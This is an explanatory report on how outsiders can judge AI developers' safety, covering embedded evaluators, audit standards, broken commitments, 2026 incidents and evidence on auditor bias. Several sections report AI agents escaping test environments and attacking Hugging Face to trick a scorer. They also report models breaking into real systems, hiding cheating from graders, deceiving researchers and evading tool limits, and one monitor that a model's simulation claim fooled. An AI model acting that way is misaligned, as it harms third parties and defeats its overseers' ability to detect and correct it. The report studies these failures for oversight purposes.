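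OpenAI may ask all its assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication, but it can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement. At Anthropic, METR published its assessment one week after finishing the work, so any checks by the company caused little delay.

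Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see at least one internal model, but that it can publish only results about released ones. This restriction is serious because if Transluce found that the internal model was deceptive, it would have to leave this out of its public report. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can appeal to that committee in disputes over access or redactions. The people who oversee OpenAI could therefore act on a bad result that investors and rivals never saw.

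OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

METR will examine misconduct by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can choose what to investigate within the agreed access. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful to outsiders who want an independent judgement.

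Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but points out that Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The terms OpenAI has announced do not yet match that offer, and Transluce's description of its access supports this criticism. A short, limited pilot may still be a sensible way to work out security and procedures, but the criticism will be stronger if OpenAI doesn't widen access in 2027.

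Anthropic has granted more access than OpenAI, but this alone doesn't show that its models are safer or that the public will learn more. METR had broad access at Anthropic, but its report left out most of its best evidence. Apollo, with narrower access, might publish more of what it sees. Nobody can compare the results yet, because Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December and Apollo's will continue into 2027.

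Even then, the results will measure different things. If Apollo finds no attempt at subversion in OpenAI's models and METR finds that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, neither finding shows which company is safer. METR works with both companies and is probably best placed to compare them, but when it reported on four companies, it deliberately avoided comparing them.

### Can METR check a company that invites it in?

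In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges is responding to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors governments place inside banks.

Gyges questions METR's independence because of its social ties and funding. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The rules for financial auditors would prohibit many close personal relationships. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR grew. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the donors expected this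 money to reach METR but concedes that nobody can prove it.

METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, which removes a pressure that has biased auditors in experiments. But it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges notes these can be worth millions of dollars. METR used its tokens in the November assessment mostly to analyse data, but it says it also uses tokens from companies for its general research and engineering, so losing them would affect more than one audit. However, it has worked with five companies and doesn't depend on a single supplier. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, several times the amount Gyges traces through RAND.

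Gyges' objection about staff is harder to answer, because METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took roughly half a year of one person's working time in total. That may be enough to study one question, since auditors work from samples, but a team of six can't follow everything the company does. METR's new funding could help if it can hire enough qualified people.

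METR also has no legal authority over Anthropic. Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR acknowledged a similar problem in its report on the four companies, where it wrote that it needs good working relationships with developers and that this affected both the option of silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. A reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

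METR discloses the conditions under which it works. It publishes its principles as *Our approach to working with AI companies*, and it can tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These rules reveal some kinds of influence, but not which questions METR decided not to ask because an answer might have damaged a relationship. They also don't give METR any power to stop a release.

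Gyges published the essay in September, before METR said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. That finding counts against the idea that METR's friendships prevent it from criticising the company, but it doesn't weaken the points about staff and authority. So far, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from the models in these automation reviews was low. Both organisations will face more pressure if METR concludes that the risk is high and Anthropic wants to continue.

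A funder can reasonably treat METR's reports as better evidence than a developer's unchecked word, but shouldn't assume METR would discover or prevent serious misconduct, because its access currently depends on the consent of the companies it assesses.

### A scale for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would help readers judge how much an audit proves. At low levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

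| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for leading AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
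| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A full audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They would also disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and a job at a developer. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

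By these definitions, METR's report on four companies fits AAL-1 best. It considered company practices as well as models, as AAL-2 does, but it relied heavily on information the companies supplied. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 because the evaluators had internal data, interviews and access like an employee's, but their November assessment covered only one source of danger. The pilots at OpenAI are too narrow to meet AAL-2's requirement for a broad assessment. None of these audits could rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditors.

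Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them change. Audit findings can already be months old when they are published. METR published its judgement on Anthropic's July 15 models almost four months later, on November 5. Its report on the four companies described February and March but appeared in May, and METR expected agents' abilities to change substantially within months. Someone deciding in December whether to defer to a developer would need to know whether either conclusion still held.

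Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, so some contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing. The proposal also calls for a nonprofit body to oversee auditors. This body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Without it, a developer that disliked a strict auditor could look for a more lenient one, and both audits might carry the same label.

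### What the Accord and Illinois require

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their first auditors before those standards exist.

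OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If they do count, one company could keep the pledge with a six-week study of selected tests, and another with a permanent team that has access to most of its systems. A government official who knew only that both had hired an auditor could tell almost nothing about which was safer.

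*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a state law that requires large developers of the most capable models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This legal duty makes it harder for a developer to escape scrutiny by quietly ending its relationship with an auditor, but it doesn't by itself make the results comparable. If auditors checked each developer against its own safety framework, a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with demanding ones. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework about twice as high as xAI's, yet under such audits both companies could truthfully report full compliance.

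For audits to be comparable, auditors would need to ask the same questions about the same period, with similar access and the same redaction rules. METR's report on four companies came close, covering a single period with common questions, but METR withheld the comparison. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If each developer writes its own claims, the most cautiously worded ones will be the easiest to verify. A regulator could instead give every auditor the same list of claims. The four that Apollo is testing at OpenAI would be a usable start: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't produce it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

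## Track records: promises, incidents and costly choices

A developer's track record covers years, including times when caution was inconvenient, while an audit covers only a few weeks or months. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did, and look at how it handled its failures and what it gave up for safety. People who have worked there can sometimes explain why it acted as it did.

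### Promises and what companies did about them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

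Two researchers separately decided whether each company's documents satisfied each of the 30 indicators, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

OpenAI met one more indicator than Anthropic. That difference means little, because the two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, about seven per company. The gap between OpenAI, which met 25 indicators, and Apple, which met four, is too large for such disagreements to explain.

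A high score is still weak evidence that a company kept its word. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and they gave credit for a documented step towards a promise even if the company also acted against that promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they made no models that produce them. A zero is just as ambiguous, since a company may have good protection against theft and prefer not to describe it. The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway.

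Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. By November 2025 eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

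Twelve companies did publish a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Magic and the Korean company NAVER, so anyone can check that they kept this promise. It is much harder to establish whether the companies then follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them.

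More specific promises are easier to judge. Google had promised the US government, and again at the Seoul summit, to report publicly on its models' abilities and limits. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. Google published a card some weeks later, and an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre.

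Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. It also noted that OpenAI had decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. All three companies published less than their critics expected within a few weeks, so Google's lapse is only weak evidence that it was less careful than the other two.

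OpenAI's best-known broken promise dates from July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and never given it close to a fifth. OpenAI could say that the four years had not run out, but it had set no yearly schedule and published no figures, so outsiders could not have checked its progress even if the team had survived.

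xAI published a draft framework in time for the February 2025 deadline, applied it only to unspecified future models, and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment belongs in the same record, though Anthropic announced the change and explained it, whereas OpenAI never announced that it had abandoned its pledge of computing power.

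Counting broken promises would reward companies that promise little. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observed that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals contained no goal for alignment. A count of broken promises therefore can't include a missed alignment goal from that roadmap. The Seoul promise allows a fairer comparison because many companies made it in the same words.

### The break-ins of 2026

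In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

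OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

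The agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards since May. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they also overloaded an internal file repository in early July, and that OpenAI found they had compromised the repository when it investigated the outage. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

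OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

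*Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google, by contrast, confirmed the May break-ins in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations attacked | Hugging Face and several other services | Three in the first report, with a fourth incident found later | Three companies |
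| What brought the case to light | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's own alert and investigation | Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's announcement | A newspaper investigation |
| Time from the event to the developer's public account | About a week after the peak | Three to four months for the earliest case in the first report, about eight for the fourth | About four months |

OpenAI gave its account soonest, but hundreds of agents attacking one company are easier to notice than a single agent. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything. Anthropic's slower discovery therefore doesn't prove that its monitoring was worse, but it does show that nobody had been checking those test runs closely. Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of them afterward.

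A developer's first explanation also deserves caution. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. In September it withdrew the milder reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had rerun parts of the worst case with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Publishing the correction counts in Anthropic's favour, but someone who compared the two companies in early August would have relied on a distinction that Anthropic no longer fully accepted five weeks later.

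OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in outsiders, on different terms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and that the model mainly responsible was a prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. METR and Redwood Research could study only how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated in the attack. Their data came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, which left out the message boards of the previous two months and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which runs for an initial eight weeks, is wider. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But OpenAI's narrower inquiry produced a 91-page public report within about six weeks of the attack.

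### One training error at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed the same kind of mistake in training, which makes them easier to compare. Each accidentally let the system that assigns rewards also grade models' written reasoning, which all three try to avoid. Developers read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a model whose reasoning is graded can learn to leave those signs out.

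Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. As Cheng quotes it, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

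OpenAI found the error in the training of several models it had already released, with a new automated system built to look for it. OpenAI also presented evidence that the models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. At Anthropic, the error affected about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and this was at least the second separate incident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the repetition as the main problem, because developers will need reliable processes when AI does more of the work and people check less of it.

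That criticism is fair. A first accident may be bad luck, but a second suggests that the company fixed the particular fault without fixing whatever allowed it to happen. Yet the three disclosures aren't enough to rank the companies. Google reported a small experiment, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in major models. Google may have made fewer such errors, or it may have searched fewer of its training runs.

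### Why a more open developer can look worse

The public sees only the incidents that a developer, a victim or a journalist brings to light. A developer with more incidents can therefore have fewer on its public record if it detects or reports a smaller share of them. Leaving aside victims and journalists, if a developer has 10 incidents, detects 80 percent of them and reports 90 percent of those it detects, the public sees about seven. If another has 20 incidents, detects 30 percent and reports half of those, the public sees three.

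This *disclosure bias* affected incident counts in 2026. Before the Wall Street Journal's investigation, a list of known incidents would have included nothing from Google's May test. Anthropic's total rose because the company kept looking. After missing a case in its scan of 141,006 test runs, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts but found nothing else as serious. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added much milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website, or using link-shortening services to get round a limit on one of its tools. Counting each of these as an incident would make Anthropic look worse than a company whose models did the same things unobserved.

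Reporting an incident can even be evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that 30 percent of careful developers and 60 percent of careless ones have a serious incident in a given year, and that 60 percent of the careful developers that have one report it before anyone else does, compared with 20 percent of the careless ones. A self-reported incident then has a likelihood ratio of (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.2), or 1.5, which raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50 percent to 60 percent. If journalists are equally likely to uncover any incident a developer keeps quiet, an incident they uncover has a ratio of (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.8), or 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50 percent to 20 percent.

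These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If careless developers reported half their incidents, a self-reported incident would lower the belief to about 38 percent. Once observers start rewarding disclosure, careless companies will have a reason to disclose more incidents, especially minor ones. Severity also matters, because a developer that lets hundreds of agents attack another company has a serious problem even if it admits it promptly.

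A funder could compare how long each developer took to notice an incident, who told the public, what the developer changed, and whether the same fault returned, rather than just counting incidents. Publishing how many test runs developers had searched would also help. In its first report, Anthropic identified six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about four in 100,000. OpenAI and Google would need to publish similar figures for similarly difficult tests before anyone could compare rates.

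OpenAI and Anthropic both report making substantial changes after the summer's incidents. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, tools and actions, and now isolates models more strictly during tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused hacking tests of unreleased models, built software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

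A repair is more convincing when the developer reports how well it works. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. In a replica of that case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The replica may not predict what the newer models would do on the real internet.

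Anthropic's four incidents all took place in exercises from one supplier, which the July report names as Irregular. Irregular also found the similar case in which OpenAI's models attacked a real website. When two developers share a supplier, one mistake by that supplier can put an incident on both their records. Both developers were responsible for checking the supplier's work, but the incidents are weaker evidence about the difference between them than two unrelated failures would be.

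### Choices that cost something

A developer's restraint is better evidence than its promises if the restraint was expensive and had no other obvious purpose. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI abandoned a model that it had planned to launch in October and had expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

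The table compares that decision with four others. The older ones date from before the companies had their present customers and investors.

| Choice | What it cost | Another possible motive | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The work on the model and roughly a month's delay to an upgrade | Customers dislike a product that deceives them or exceeds its instructions | That OpenAI did not release it, but not how badly it failed |
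| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month and moves staff to security, 2026 | The time of about 150 product engineers, and most new features for a period | Faulty tasks waste training, and theft would hurt the business | Very little without inside access |
| Anthropic holds back the first version of Claude, 2022 | Possibly an early lead in chatbots | A small company may not have been ready to serve the public | The date of release, but not the reason for waiting |
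| Google keeps its LaMDA chatbot from general release, 2021 to 2023 | Possibly the same lead | Fear of embarrassment, and of harming its search business | The delay, because Google had shown LaMDA publicly in 2021 |
| OpenAI delays the full version of GPT-2, 2019 | Little, because OpenAI had no product to sell | Publicity | The delay, and the staged releases in between |

OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so customers already had something new. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The decision also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially damaging. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have done the same. Still, OpenAI could have released the model with extra filters and described its faults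 in a system card, and a careless company would have been tempted to. The decision is some evidence of care, and it would be stronger evidence if an outside evaluator had seen the test results and could say how close the model came to passing.

Anthropic began its freeze in April, before the summer's incidents became public. It flagged more than 10 percent of the training tasks in use, for problems ranging from faults that let a model cheat to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after repairing them. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. If the 150 engineers each spent two months on the security work, that would total about 25 person-years. This is a real expense, but security and working training tasks are also good for business, so a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe could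 have reasons to pay for them. Anthropic described most of this in August, when it was answering for the break-ins and had an incentive to emphasise its earlier efforts.

Anthropic's and Google's early chatbots show how competition can end restraint. Both companies held their chatbots back while they had little ground to lose by waiting. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude and Google opened Bard to the public within a week of each other in March 2023. OpenAI's choices created the pressure, but a rival judging how either company would behave in a close race should give more weight to these releases than to the delay before them.

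Outsiders can confirm a refusal most easily when the customer complains, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The reason for a delay is harder to confirm. An embedded evaluator could help by recording the company's test results and planned launch date before a release decision. If the company then delayed, the evaluator could say whether safety was the reason.

### What insiders add, and what colours it

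Employees see decisions that never become public. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic. A critic who moves to a competitor stands to gain from the criticism, but he may also have moved because he believed it. His complaint about computing power is more useful than his general claim about safety, because several other people told reporters the same thing and OpenAI could have disproved it with figures.

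Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant a serious failure or the ordinary compromises of a growing company. The number of public resignations is a poor measure of a developer's safety. More people leave a large company, and a company known for safety attracts people who are more likely to resign over safety concerns and say so publicly.

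OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, declined to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Someone who risks that much to remain free to speak is probably sincere, though he may still be mistaken. The agreements also mean that other former employees' silence before 2024 was no evidence that they were satisfied.

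A regulator who receives a formal complaint can demand documents and question witnesses, which a reader of a resignation letter can't do. In July 2024, for example, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. But an unresolved complaint is only an accusation, and lawyers frame complaints around what the law prohibits, so they may leave out the danger that troubled the employee most.

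Staff can err in a company's favour as well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They may have acted out of loyalty, confidence in his leadership or pressure from colleagues. They also had a financial interest in his return, because the crisis endangered a pending sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The letter is therefore poor evidence about whether the board's concerns were justified. Many Anthropic employees signed a 2026 letter calling for coordination to slow AI development, but some of the company's senior leaders signed it too. An employee who publicly contradicts those leaders provides more information than one who agrees with them.

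A survey can reach people who would never resign or write an open letter, but its value depends on who answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 employees respond and 80 percent of them trust the company's safety process. The true figure would be 92 percent if everyone who didn't respond also trusted it, and 32 percent if none of them did. Even a full response would leave out people who had already quit because they distrusted the process. METR found fault with Anthropic's survey of how its staff used AI, and questions about whether one's employer is safe are more sensitive. To compare developers, an outside body would have to ask each developer's staff the same questions, guarantee anonymity and publish the response rates.

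### When the stakes, owners and leaders change

A company's track record predicts its future behavior best when the same people face a similar choice under similar pressure. AI companies change too quickly for those conditions to last long. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it delayed GPT-2 and now has a commercial business with more than a billion users. Google merged its two main AI labs in 2023. xAI has become part of SpaceX, and Anthropic has grown from a small research company into one of the largest businesses in the industry.

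The effect of such changes is easy to underestimate. Suppose a good record makes a funder 80 percent confident that a developer is careful. Suppose also that each year there is a 20 percent chance of a change in owners or leaders large enough to make the record uninformative, which should return the funder's confidence to 50 percent. After three years, the chance that no such change has happened is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If the funder has no new evidence and can't tell whether one has happened, its confidence should have fallen to about 65 percent.

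Even if nobody leaves, a company's record is weaker evidence of how it will act when the stakes are higher. OpenAI has shown that it will give up about a month's advantage when a model fails its tests, and Anthropic has shown that it will move 150 engineers. Neither has shown what it would do if a delay meant losing the lead for good, or if its investors stood to lose most of their money. The record shows the minimum a company has been willing to give up for safety, and the decisions that matter for deference could require far greater sacrifices.

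Past conduct is a better guide to smaller decisions. A foundation considering a second grant can check whether the developer spent the first as agreed, and a customer can check how quickly the developer reported previous faults. Both can also write what they need into a contract. OpenAI's pledge of computing power had no such protection. Ten months after the pledge, both leaders of the team had left, and nobody outside the company had the right to demand the rest of the computing power.

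## What distorts the judges

Everyone who judges an AI developer has interests, such as winning the next contract, weakening a competitor or getting into the news. How much these interests distort a judgement about AI is hard to measure, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Economists have measured the effect in industries where somebody could check the judgements.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

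In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state recertified auditors every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking the required measurements at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

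With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
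- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also commissioned re-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 percent of plants emitted more dust and soot than the law allowed, but in the re-checks 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of all readings as legal, or about a third of the readings they called legal.

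The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. By the same arithmetic, only about 8 percent of the readings that auditors called legal were now false. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned it to. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

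Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in the study.

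The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if no one re-checked the audits, and an auditor known for leniency would still win more business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

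People could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect, but not how much better. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better, and called the old system a straw man. But companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random and bar them from having financial ties to the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.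 However, Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

### Credit ratings when the payer or the competition changed

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

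When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a high rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Nobody could have spotted a bias that small in a single rating. It could be detected only because both agencies had rated many of the same bonds, and there are too few leading AI developers for a similar test.

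A rating agency still has a conflict of interest when investors pay for its ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that an agency paid by investors tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so those who want high yields benefit from generous ratings. An AI auditor could face the same pressure if a government barred its departments from buying unaudited models, because a department that had already chosen a supplier would want that supplier's model to pass.

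Competition between agencies may also distort ratings. Fitch, a smaller agency, issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch had a large market share with those where it had a small one. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. In one calculation, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

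One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to profit from it later, so it has less reason to do so when a new competitor reduces those profits. Becker and Milbourn also considered whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict, but found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in those industries.

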